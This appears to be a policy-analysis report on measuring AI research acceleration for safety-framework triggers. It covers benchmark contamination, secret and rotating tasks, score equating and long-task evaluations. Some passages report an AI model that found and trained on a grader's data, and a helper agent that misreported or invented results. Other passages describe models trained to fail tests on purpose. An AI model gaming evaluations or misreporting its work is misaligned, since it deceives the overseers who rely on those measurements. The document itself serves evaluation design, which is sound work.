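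The cause of the acceleration was even harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. The policy requires only that automation be a plausible and substantial cause, which is easier to establish than an exact share. Honest experts could still disagree about that, and a company that wanted to avoid the trigger could point to its hiring.

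### Met because of what Anthropic expected

In its securities filing of early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said this conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

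The word "expect" makes up for a serious weakness in any measure of speed, which can register acceleration only after it has begun. If the rate of progress doubled overnight and an evaluator compared the latest twelve months with the baseline, the average would be 1.25 times the old rate after three months, 1.5 times after six, and double only after a full year. A shorter window reacts faster but contains fewer models, so one unusual model, such as Mythos Preview, can set off a false alarm. METR placed the change of pace around October 2025, and Anthropic declared the threshold met 13 months later.

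By allowing expectations to count, Anthropic could act before the observed rate had clearly doubled. However, this makes the trigger depend on a forecast, which capability triggers are meant to avoid. Forecasts of research acceleration have been poor. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. A company can also choose a forecast that suits it. Anthropic's stated expectation is more credible because it went against the company's interest in avoiding extra duties. But a company that expected no doubling would be equally hard to contradict, because it would hold the evidence.

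Anthropic's forecast had some support. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted, so outsiders have to take this on trust.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind measure the same danger

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep doing so for several months. Like Anthropic's threshold, the second Critical test measures the rate of progress, but it requires a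 fivefold acceleration instead of a doubling.

OpenAI also publishes figures on the work its agents do. In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

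Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates differed widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for inference (running a finished model for users).

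This measure is closer to the danger than a benchmark score, because the tasks are part of the company's actual research. Staff also bring new tasks every day, so they can't leak into training data the way a public suite can. But the share of tasks completed can't exceed 100%, so it will eventually saturate. The rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is a gain of about 1.05 on the logit scale. At that pace, agents would reach 90% in about another 16 months, or early 2028. That date is very rough because it rests on only two measurements, but it suggests that even a measure taken from real work might be useful for only two or three years before OpenAI had to switch to longer tasks.

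The completion rate also depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. As agents improve, researchers will probably hand over harder work, so the rate could stay flat while ability rises. If researchers instead learned which tasks agents were good at and delegated only those, the rate would rise without any new ability. A regulator would want to see what kinds of task staff delegated each month, and ideally to have agents repeat a fixed sample of old tasks.

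The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also combined a level with a rate. A model would reach one threshold if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost. It would reach another if people could use it to speed up AI progress substantially, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. Google relied on RE-Bench to test Gemini 3 Pro for these abilities. But Opus 4.6 passed 97% of its runs on that suite nine months before Anthropic considered its own threshold met, so a high score is weak evidence of when progress will double. Google has since begun to publish data on internal tasks as well, in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

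### Twice the progress and twelve-minute tasks

Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic crossed its threshold before it said so. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger change in how quickly researchers work.

Her argument begins with the difference between algorithms and computing power. Because AI research speeds up only the algorithms, she estimates that algorithmic progress has to be two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better algorithms in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and computing power grows no faster than before, the rate of algorithmic progress $A$ depends on the speed of labour $L$ as

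$$A \propto \sqrt{L}$$

so labour has to become four to nine times as fast. Cotra then allows for the fact that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and arrives at roughly ten times. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Staff expressed this agreement by voting with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Similar claims had met with disbelief before. After Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour without it. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, gives a more modest estimate. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code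 per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and Kwa calculates that coding agents must have at least doubled researchers' output if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

If Cotra's model is even roughly right, a threshold of double the overall rate of progress would be reached late. Suppose algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, and AI makes researchers four times as fast. Algorithmic progress then doubles, but overall progress rises to only 1.5 times its old rate, still below the threshold. A government that wanted time to respond could set a first threshold at 1.5 times the old rate and a more demanding one at double. Anthropic itself suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of the same protections.

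Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a much less dramatic view from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time at work with the length implied by benchmark scores. For the same models, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September 2026, benchmarks implied a task length of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes).

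Naam thinks part of the explanation is that benchmark designers need tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and such tasks are tidier than real work. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. Some of the gap may have other causes, such as internal tasks that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam discusses.

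Cotra and Naam measure different things. METR estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving, while Naam estimates how much OpenAI's and Google's agents can do reliably today. Models can improve twice as fast as before and still be unreliable on tasks longer than 15 minutes. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company has not published the kind of detail OpenAI has, so his figures can't refute METR's.

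OpenAI's completion rates make a tenfold speed-up of researchers harder to believe. An agent that fails one task in five once the work takes more than 12 minutes needs frequent checking, which takes up researchers' time. But the same agents finish nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, and a researcher who runs several at once can discard the failures. Anthropic could best settle the matter by publishing its completion rates for tasks of different lengths. If its agents were no more reliable than OpenAI's, Cotra's tenfold estimate would look much too high, and METR's explanation that AI caused most of the acceleration would need re-examining.

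## Secret and regularly replaced tasks

A company can rewrite its own trigger when the tests behind it become saturated, as Anthropic did. A government that has written a test into law has more reason to keep the test useful. It can keep the tasks secret or replace them on a schedule. Both methods protect against leaked answers, but scores can still rise as models get better at the work.

### How a public task loses its value

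The clearest evidence of leaked answers concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug fixes that OpenAI selected from public Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code, and hidden tests check its fix. But the original human fixes are on GitHub, a code-sharing site that many developers use as a source of training data for their models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment that used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. All three could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks. Google's model did so for one task given only its ID.

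GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the bug report didn't specify. The model's reasoning included information from the project's release notes about when programmers had added the parameter.

Contamination means that a model has had access to a test's tasks or answers. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes it as most serious for tests of reproduction and discovery, because these use published papers that are very likely in the training data. Agents can also find answers on the web during a test, which inflates scores even if the tasks were not in the training data.

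Developers can fit an agent to a test without training it on the answers. Nadgir and colleagues describe adjusting prompts, tools and time limits after watching an agent fail, which may suit the agent to the quirks of that test. Researchers can look for such overfitting by writing a new test that closely resembles the original. One team did this for a set of school mathematics problems and found that accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new test, though memorised answers could explain some of the drop.

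Even if a test is secret, a developer learns something about it from each attempt. Suppose a test has 40 yes-or-no questions and the developer sees only its total score. By changing one answer at a time and checking whether the total rises or falls, the developer can work out the whole answer key in 40 attempts. Research tasks don't have such simple answers, but a developer can still test many versions of a model and report the result it prefers.

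Under a legal trigger, that may well be the lowest result. A model that passes 95% of such tasks has a 5% chance of missing a 36-pass threshold in one test, but a roughly 40% chance of missing it at least once in ten tests. A developer that knows the tasks could also train its model to fail them, so leaked tasks could cause missed warnings, although accidental contamination tends to cause false alarms.

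Secrecy keeps answers out of training data and off the web, and it makes tuning to particular tasks difficult. It does little about repeated testing. Replacement limits the damage from all these leaks, because knowledge of the old tasks is less useful on new ones. But if the new tasks are public, they stay clean only until developers gather training data for their next models. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a system for comparing agents on tasks that users have just written, states the condition formally. A task written at time $s$ is contaminated for a model whose training data ends at time $t$ if

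$$s \le t$$

The date alone isn't enough, since a new task may closely copy an old one, so the system also checks for duplicates.

### Who holds a secret test

A secret test has to start with tasks that nobody has published. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of 100 coding tasks, experts wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from public projects. The test's designers then compared the tasks with 93 public benchmark datasets and kept 76 of the tasks private. If tasks must go online, OpenAI recommends protecting them with a password. It also recommends canary strings, unique pieces of text that let developers find the files and remove them from training data, though this only works if developers look for the strings.

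The next decision is where to run the test. If testers use a model on the developer's servers, they send the developer every task and have to rely on a contract or technical restrictions to stop the developer from keeping the tasks. If the developer runs the test itself, it needs the tasks and probably the scoring code too. The tasks are safest if the developer puts a copy of the model on computers that the testers control, but those computers need very strong security because the model is worth far more to a thief than the tasks.

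The agent must not be able to reach the answers either. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reported that the model had found the grader's data in a forecasting task and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such runs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes exploits that work when scoring runs in the agent's workspace but fail under a locked scoring procedure.

A developer that is told only whether its model passed learns little about the tasks, but it also can't point out errors in them. People found many of CORE-Bench's faults only when they read the logs of strong agents. Esposito and Zhang say that publishing the tasks makes a test less valid, while publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them makes it more valid. They propose a protected pool of tasks with public procedures and independent governance. An independent reviewer could then examine disputed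 tasks without revealing them to the developer.

The number of tests an agency can run with a secret pool of tasks depends on how it uses them. Suppose the pool has 400 tasks and the agency draws 40 at random for each test. It will have used about 41% of the pool after five tests and about 65% after ten. If it instead divides the pool into ten sets and uses each only once, every test consists of unseen tasks, but none are left after the tenth. Using each set only once is the safest policy when the developer can see the tasks, but it is expensive. At the $9,123 per human attempt that Jaffe and Sherburn paid, two attempts at each of 40 tasks would cost about $730,000 per set.

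### An unpublished task for Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting results on the AI research tasks that had a maximum score, because they no longer distinguished between its recent models. A secret task still showed a difference. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution involved five key insights. It rediscovered four of them, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

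Anthropic did not name the testers. A third-party summary titled *METR* attributes the test to METR, but the system card also mentions other partners who received an early version, so the attribution is uncertain.

The testers had no human baseline for the full problem. They estimated from people's work on a simplified version that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview had found. The task's developers thought the model was much more useful for real research than its predecessors. They also found that it judged its own ideas poorly, tested hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. These weaknesses and a severe time limit kept it from finding the last insight.

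Because the task was unpublished, memorised answers probably don't explain the result. But the gap between four successes and two is weak evidence that one model is better. If the six successes had been distributed at random among the ten opportunities, Mythos Preview would have had four or more of them 26% of the time. The task may also have suited AI unusually well, since it was self-contained and gave quick, clear feedback. Secrecy makes these doubts harder to resolve, because outside researchers can't repeat the test or check what counted as an insight.

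### Why secrecy did not prevent saturation

Akhtar and colleagues expected private test data to slow saturation, but their four private benchmarks were about as saturated as the 56 public ones. Four benchmarks are too few to settle whether private data helps. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying rate would run from 15% to 85%.

The comparison is also very weak evidence about contamination, because the team measured only how close together the top five models' scores were. Leaked answers make a benchmark look more saturated if they raise all five models to about the same score, but less saturated if they help only one and spread the scores out. A perfectly secret test can also saturate because every leading model can do the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues think developers gradually adapt to a test's format and typical content even when they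 can't see the tasks, though their data can't confirm this. They still recommend regular updates and hidden subsets that rotate.

Replacing tasks doesn't prevent saturation either, if the new ones are as easy as the old. The corrected CORE-Bench included ten new tasks of the same kind as the originals, and the top scores were still between 97% and 100%.

New tasks of equal difficulty are therefore a good way to learn why scores are high. If scores fall sharply, the old results probably owed a lot to leaks or tuning. If they stay near 100%, the test is too easy for the models, and only harder tasks will distinguish between them.

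### Keeping the threshold in the same place

Harder tasks lower every model's score, so a percentage threshold has to change with them. Suppose legislators want a duty to begin at an ability of 1 logit. On 40 tasks with a difficulty of 0, a model at that level should pass about 29, or 73%. On 40 replacements with a difficulty of 0.7, it should pass only 23, or 57%:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-0)}} \approx 0.73 \qquad \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-0.7)}} \approx 0.57$$

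If the threshold stays at 73%, a model now needs an ability of 1.7 to reach it, so the trigger fires later even though the wording of the law hasn't changed. In the earlier example of four models, 0.7 logits was more than half the usual gap between successive models.

Equating means adjusting scores so that a threshold means the same thing on both versions. This requires evaluators to know how much harder the new test is. They can't tell from the new scores alone, because either harder tasks or weaker models could cause a low score. They usually solve this by including anchor tasks, which are identical in both versions.

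Suppose evaluators add ten anchor tasks to each test without counting them towards the score. They estimate task difficulty separately for each version, setting the average of the 40 scored tasks to 0 both times. The anchors have an average difficulty of 0.2 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new one. Since the anchors themselves haven't changed, the difference comes from the scales:

$$0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.7$$

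Evaluators therefore add 0.7 to convert an ability from the new scale to the old. The threshold ability of 1 on the old scale becomes 0.3 on the new scale, which gives the correct threshold of 57%.

Ten anchors give only a rough estimate. If the shifts of individual anchors typically vary by 0.5 logits, their average has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.16 logits. That makes the new threshold uncertain by about four percentage points in either direction.

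Anchors are also more likely to leak than other tasks, because evaluators reuse them. Suppose a leak makes them 0.5 logits easier for models. The calculated shift becomes 1.2 instead of 0.7, and the threshold drops to 45%, so the duty begins too early. If developers trained their models to fail the anchors, the threshold would rise. Evaluators can reduce both risks by dropping any anchor whose difficulty has changed much more than the others'. They can also use some of each version's new tasks as anchors for the next version.

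Evaluators should run the old and new versions side by side before the old one saturates, while they can still estimate how difficult the anchors are. If the old version has already saturated, they can run older, weaker models on both versions, as long as those models are still available.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, uses version numbers instead of equating. Its designers plan to release sets of 300 tasks, each set harder than the last, and to report every score with its version. This allows fair comparisons between models tested on the same version, but it doesn't show how a score on one version compares with a score on the next. A government would need to know that to keep its threshold constant.

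### New coding tasks every month

The cloud company Nebius has a long public record of regularly replacing the tasks in its coding test, SWE-rebench. The test covers software repair rather than AI research, but maintaining an AI research test would involve similar problems.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated way to produce tasks. The team collected about 450,000 proposed code changes linked to bug reports or feature requests. Simple filters, such as requiring each change to include tests, left about 153,400. A language model then wrote installation instructions, which worked for at least one task in 31% of the projects. Finally, the team ran the tests before and after applying the human fix, and kept a task only if the fix made failing tests pass. This left 21,336 tasks, or about one for every 21 changes collected.

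Once the system exists, each new task needs little human work, though Nebius' *Behind SWE-rebench* notes that it takes more than one machine to build and run so many software environments quickly. The quality of the tasks is less certain. The team trained a model to predict whether a task's tests were sound, and it agreed with human reviewers 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

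Nebius runs the tests itself and gives most models the same simple scaffold. It marks results as possibly contaminated if they include tasks older than the model's release. The January 2026 batch had 48 tasks, according to AI-Radar, and February's had 57. Nebius then switched to larger, less frequent batches, starting with 110 tasks for March to May. The larger size makes scores more precise. A score of 65% has a standard error of about six points on 57 tasks and 4.5 on 110. By June, the leaderboard's public collection had grown to 860 tasks.

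The January and February results show how far scores can move between batches. The table uses figures from SWE-rebench (2026) and AI-Radar.

| System | January | February | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 51.0% | 64.4% | 0.55 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 43.8% | 57.4% | 0.55 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | 0.58 |
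| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | 0.61 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9% | 58.5% | 0.84 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 52.9% | 58.4% | 0.22 |

The first seven systems gained between 13 and 21 points, although the models were the same in both months. The February tasks may have been easier, but Nebius had also changed the rules. It removed a limit of 80 steps, stopped giving models worked demonstrations, and for some tasks supplied the names of functions that the hidden tests used. Opus 4.6 gained 13.6 points in Nebius's scaffold but only 5.5 in Claude Code, which has its own scaffold. This suggests the changes to Nebius's scaffold explain much of the rise.

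A trigger set at 60% would not have fired for any system in January, but in February it would have fired for ten, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already several months old. Evaluators could have prevented this by adjusting the threshold, using the unchanged models in the same way as anchor tasks. The seven models in Nebius's scaffold gained 0.65 logits on average, so a 60% threshold in January corresponds to about 74% in February, which no system reached.

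### Whether task-writing can keep pace

Fresh coding tasks are plentiful because programmers fix bugs every day. SWE-bench-Live (2025), a similar project, grew from 1,319 tasks to 1,565 between May and June 2025. Automated collection can therefore probably keep ahead of contamination in coding, but the tasks it finds don't become harder just because models improve.

Models can quickly catch up with a harder test, as they did with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The score rose by about 2.6 on the logit scale, and at that pace models would go from passing half the tasks on a new test to 90% in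 about seven months. The broken tasks make this estimate rough.

For *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, published in October, 23 software engineers judged the tasks that automated audits had flagged. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. The leading models were already close to saturating the corrected version when it came out.

AI can help maintain benchmarks. OpenAI found that agents could inspect tasks and failed attempts in much greater depth than was previously practical, though human reviewers still found more broken tasks than the agents did. Designers can also make tasks harder by combining more steps or applications, as *OS-Omni* proposes. This may be easier than inventing new research problems, but longer workflows don't necessarily require better research judgement.

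Writers of hard tasks have already fallen behind the most capable models. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in its capability index were too easy for Mythos Preview, and called the supply of frontier benchmarks "still a bottleneck". METR had similar trouble when it tested an early version of the model in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. To narrow that range, METR would need more tasks near its upper end, and a single human attempt at a 55-hour task takes longer than a normal working week.

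## Longer, open-ended and expert-graded tasks

Test designers can leave more room for improvement beyond the best current models by writing longer tasks, scoring agents on how far they improve on an earlier result, or asking experts to grade answers to an open research question. Expert grading leaves the most room, because a research paper can nearly always be better. It is also the hardest to use in a law, because two experts may disagree about whether a paper deserves publication, whereas a computer can mark the 40 tasks in the hypothetical law the same way every time.

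### Tasks that last a day or more

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) contains 134 tasks, and an agent can work on each for at least 12 hours. Thirty-nine are scientific and machine-learning problems, and the rest range from large software projects to formal mathematics and games. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours per task, with a maximum of 320.

The agent works in one isolated workspace, where it can run its own experiments, and submits its results to a second workspace that holds the hidden test cases. It gets back a score or a diagnosis, so it can learn from its mistakes without seeing the answers.

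ByteDance tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and a preview of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, running each model three times on every task. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed an S-shaped curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is working time, $S_{\max}$ is the score the model would approach with unlimited time, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time it takes to get halfway there, and $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is.

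The choice of time limit can therefore decide which model looks more capable. Suppose model A has a ceiling of 60 points and reaches half of it in 6 hours, model B has a ceiling of 80 and reaches half of it in 20 hours, and $\beta$ is 1 for both. After 12 hours, A has 40 points and B has 30. After 72 hours, A has about 55 and B about 63. If the warning threshold were 35 points at 12 hours, A would cross it and B would not, even though B scores higher when given more time.

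A regulator could try to avoid this by using the estimated ceiling instead of the score at a fixed time, but the ceiling is an extrapolation. ByteDance's curve had a typical error of 0.39 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.72 for a straight line in the logarithm of time, which has no ceiling. The curve clearly fits better, but a difference of a third of a point is a weak basis for estimating where a model's progress would stop.

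Long tasks may also lose their difficulty quickly. ByteDance found that agents' learning speed had doubled roughly every three months among models released since September 2025. If each doubling halves $t_{\text{mid}}$, a successor to model A released a year later would get halfway in 22 minutes instead of 6 hours. It would have 58 of its 60 points after 12 hours, so the length of the test would hardly matter. ByteDance chose tasks that no current agent could saturate, so agents still had room to improve in July 2026, but this doesn't show how much room is left for newer models.

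Running one model three times on all 134 tasks takes 4,824 hours of agent time, which a well-funded agency could spread over many machines. Human time is harder to find, since a single expert attempt at every task would take 7,665 hours (57.2 hours per task), or nearly four years of full-time work for one person.

Designers therefore tend to write few very long tasks and to guess how long people would need for them, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes about METR's suite. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) adds that METR averages only the successful human attempts and uses a rough estimate for tasks that nobody completed. If half of the experts give up on a task, the average time of the other half probably makes it look easier than it is. Human time is also getting harder to measure, because many developers now have AI agents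 working on several tasks at once, which makes it unclear how long any one task took (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026).

ByteDance has published 51 of the tasks, so the other 83 could in principle serve as held-out tasks. But a government would probably want someone else to hold them, because ByteDance develops models itself.

### Improving on a published result

A suite can also use a human result as the score to beat and give credit for exceeding it. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 tasks taken from 17 machine-learning papers. The agent has 24 hours, one GPU and no starting code, and tries to beat the best published human result. In one task, it trains a model to rate how closely related two sentences are in meaning, and the result to beat is a correlation of 0.854 with the correct ratings.

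Agents beat the best human result on four of the suite's 20 tasks and failed to match it on the other 16. Lupidi and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that the suite was far from saturated. However, they tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, two gpt-oss models, Devstral and CWM, all well behind the leading models of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, had never passed a run on RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its runs. The four wins are therefore weak evidence of how a leading model would have scored then, and weaker evidence for one from late 2026.

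Some of these tasks do have a maximum score. A correlation can't exceed 1, and if the human ratings contain errors, the practical limit is lower. Speed has no such obvious limit. METR (2026) used a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, when it tested Opus 5.5 before release. But improvements on such a task are hard to interpret. Cutting a training run from 100 minutes to 50 doubles its speed, and so does cutting it from 50 to 25, but the second cut may be far harder because the easy savings have gone.

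A human record also changes over time. If a law set its threshold at "10% better than the best published result", every paper that beat the record would raise the threshold for agents. Researchers increasingly use agents, so the record might soon be partly the work of AI. A legislature could fix the record as of a certain date, but agents with internet access could then look up the methods that later beat it.

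Garikaparthi and colleagues tried to limit this problem in ResearchGym by using papers too recent to be in the tested models' training data. They selected five from 1,387 candidates, all highlighted at 2025 conferences. For each one, they kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods used for comparison, but removed the paper's own method. The agent has to invent something better than the older methods. Its target is the paper's score, which Garikaparthi and colleagues checked by restoring the removed method and rerunning it.

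An agent using GPT-5 completed about a quarter of the sub-tasks on average. It improved on the supplied methods in one of 15 runs, by 11.5%, and that run also beat the paper's own solution. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that Claude Code running Opus 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5.2 also succeeded occasionally but not reliably.

One success in 15 runs gives a 95% Wilson interval of 1% to 30%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs cover only five tasks. All three models predate the large jump in RE-Bench scores in February 2026. Since then, the five papers have had time to enter the training data of newer models, so a high score today could reflect memorization as well as research ability.

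A law that used ResearchGym scores would also need to account for how they are calculated, which is by dividing the agent's score by the authors' score. If the best supplied method reaches 0.80 and the authors reached 0.84, an agent that returns the supplied method unchanged gets 0.80/0.84, or 95%. It would cross a 90% threshold despite having contributed nothing. RE-Bench avoids this by subtracting the starting score first.

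These suites are cheap compared with most research. ResearchGym costs $10 to $20 per run and needs one GPU, so a small agency could repeat a company's result. But they all score success with a metric chosen in advance, and they don't test the ability to choose which question to pursue or decide what evidence would answer it.

### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade the results. They call this method shadow evaluation because the agent works on the original researchers' question without seeing their findings. The answers are not in any training data, and the graders have already spent months on the problem.

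Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The Personas paper was about the characters language models take on and how far people can control them. The TabPFN paper was about models that make predictions from tables of data, and how to detect new data that such a model can't handle. Their authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and advised on how much computing power an answer would need.

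Each agent ran Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional GPU credit, its own computer and full access to the web. The team gave it five days, later extended to six. The agent could ask for criticism from a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and from three outside AI reviewing tools. People also intervened to repair a fault in the scaffold and to ask for a more readable final version.

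The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering, apart from the scaffold repair. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing GPU machines and wrote complete papers. This surprised the team, since nine of the 11 co-authors who answered a survey question beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own early attempts. The Personas agent also found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave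 more widely, a minor result that interested its grader.

### How the agents failed

The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas didn't work. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small tests and artificial data. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining days on a paper reporting the negative result. Its grader called that conclusion a huge leap from a few failed attempts. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

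Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents needed to redesign the experiments or start again, but they responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. This may be partly because the AI reviews listed serious flaws alongside trivial ones. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools.

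They also managed their resources badly. Both left more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and one declared its paper finished seven hours before the deadline, soon after another rejection. They gradually lost track of their instructions, including the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected both papers without review.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent caught all five cases in which a helper agent had misreported or invented results. A regulator should therefore not infer research ability from honest behaviour, or honest behaviour from research ability.

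To check whether the scaffold had caused the poor result, the team repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent found a real dataset to replace the artificial ones, a clear improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. The agent's paper again made no new contribution.

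### What two papers can establish

With two failures in two attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the underlying acceptance rate runs from 0% to 66%. The logs are stronger evidence than the scores, because similar mistakes appeared in both projects and in the rerun with a different model.

The experiment also had no human baseline under the same conditions. The original authors worked for months and used far more GPU time. A good researcher with six days might also have written a rejected paper, though probably for different reasons. The experiment shows that these agents couldn't replace a months-long project, but not how they compare with a person who has six days.

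The graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers to the questions, which could have made them harsher. The papers were so weak that any such bias probably didn't change the verdict, but it would matter much more for borderline papers, which determine when a trigger fires. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement will happen soon, which is another possible source of bias.

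They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If a company sells a restricted version of a model and uses a more capable one for its own research, a government that tests the public version will underestimate the automation inside the company.

### METR's judgment tasks

The November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that depend on judgement to METR's tests of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In the other, they scored philosophical arguments and reportedly did worse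 than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than usefulness to METR, since a design can be competent without being one that METR would adopt. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar or give the number of designs, so its account is reasonable evidence of improvement but doesn't show whether the best models now produce evaluations worth using.

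METR had 10 business days to test Opus 5.5 in September and used five tasks. One of them, a similar argument-scoring task, used a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. The philosophical arguments in the November update probably came from the same dataset or a closely related one.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes 951 critiques of written positions on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. Human experts rated each critique on several qualities, including whether it attacks a central point, how successfully it does so and how much of it is irrelevant. A model reads the position and the critique and gives its own ratings.

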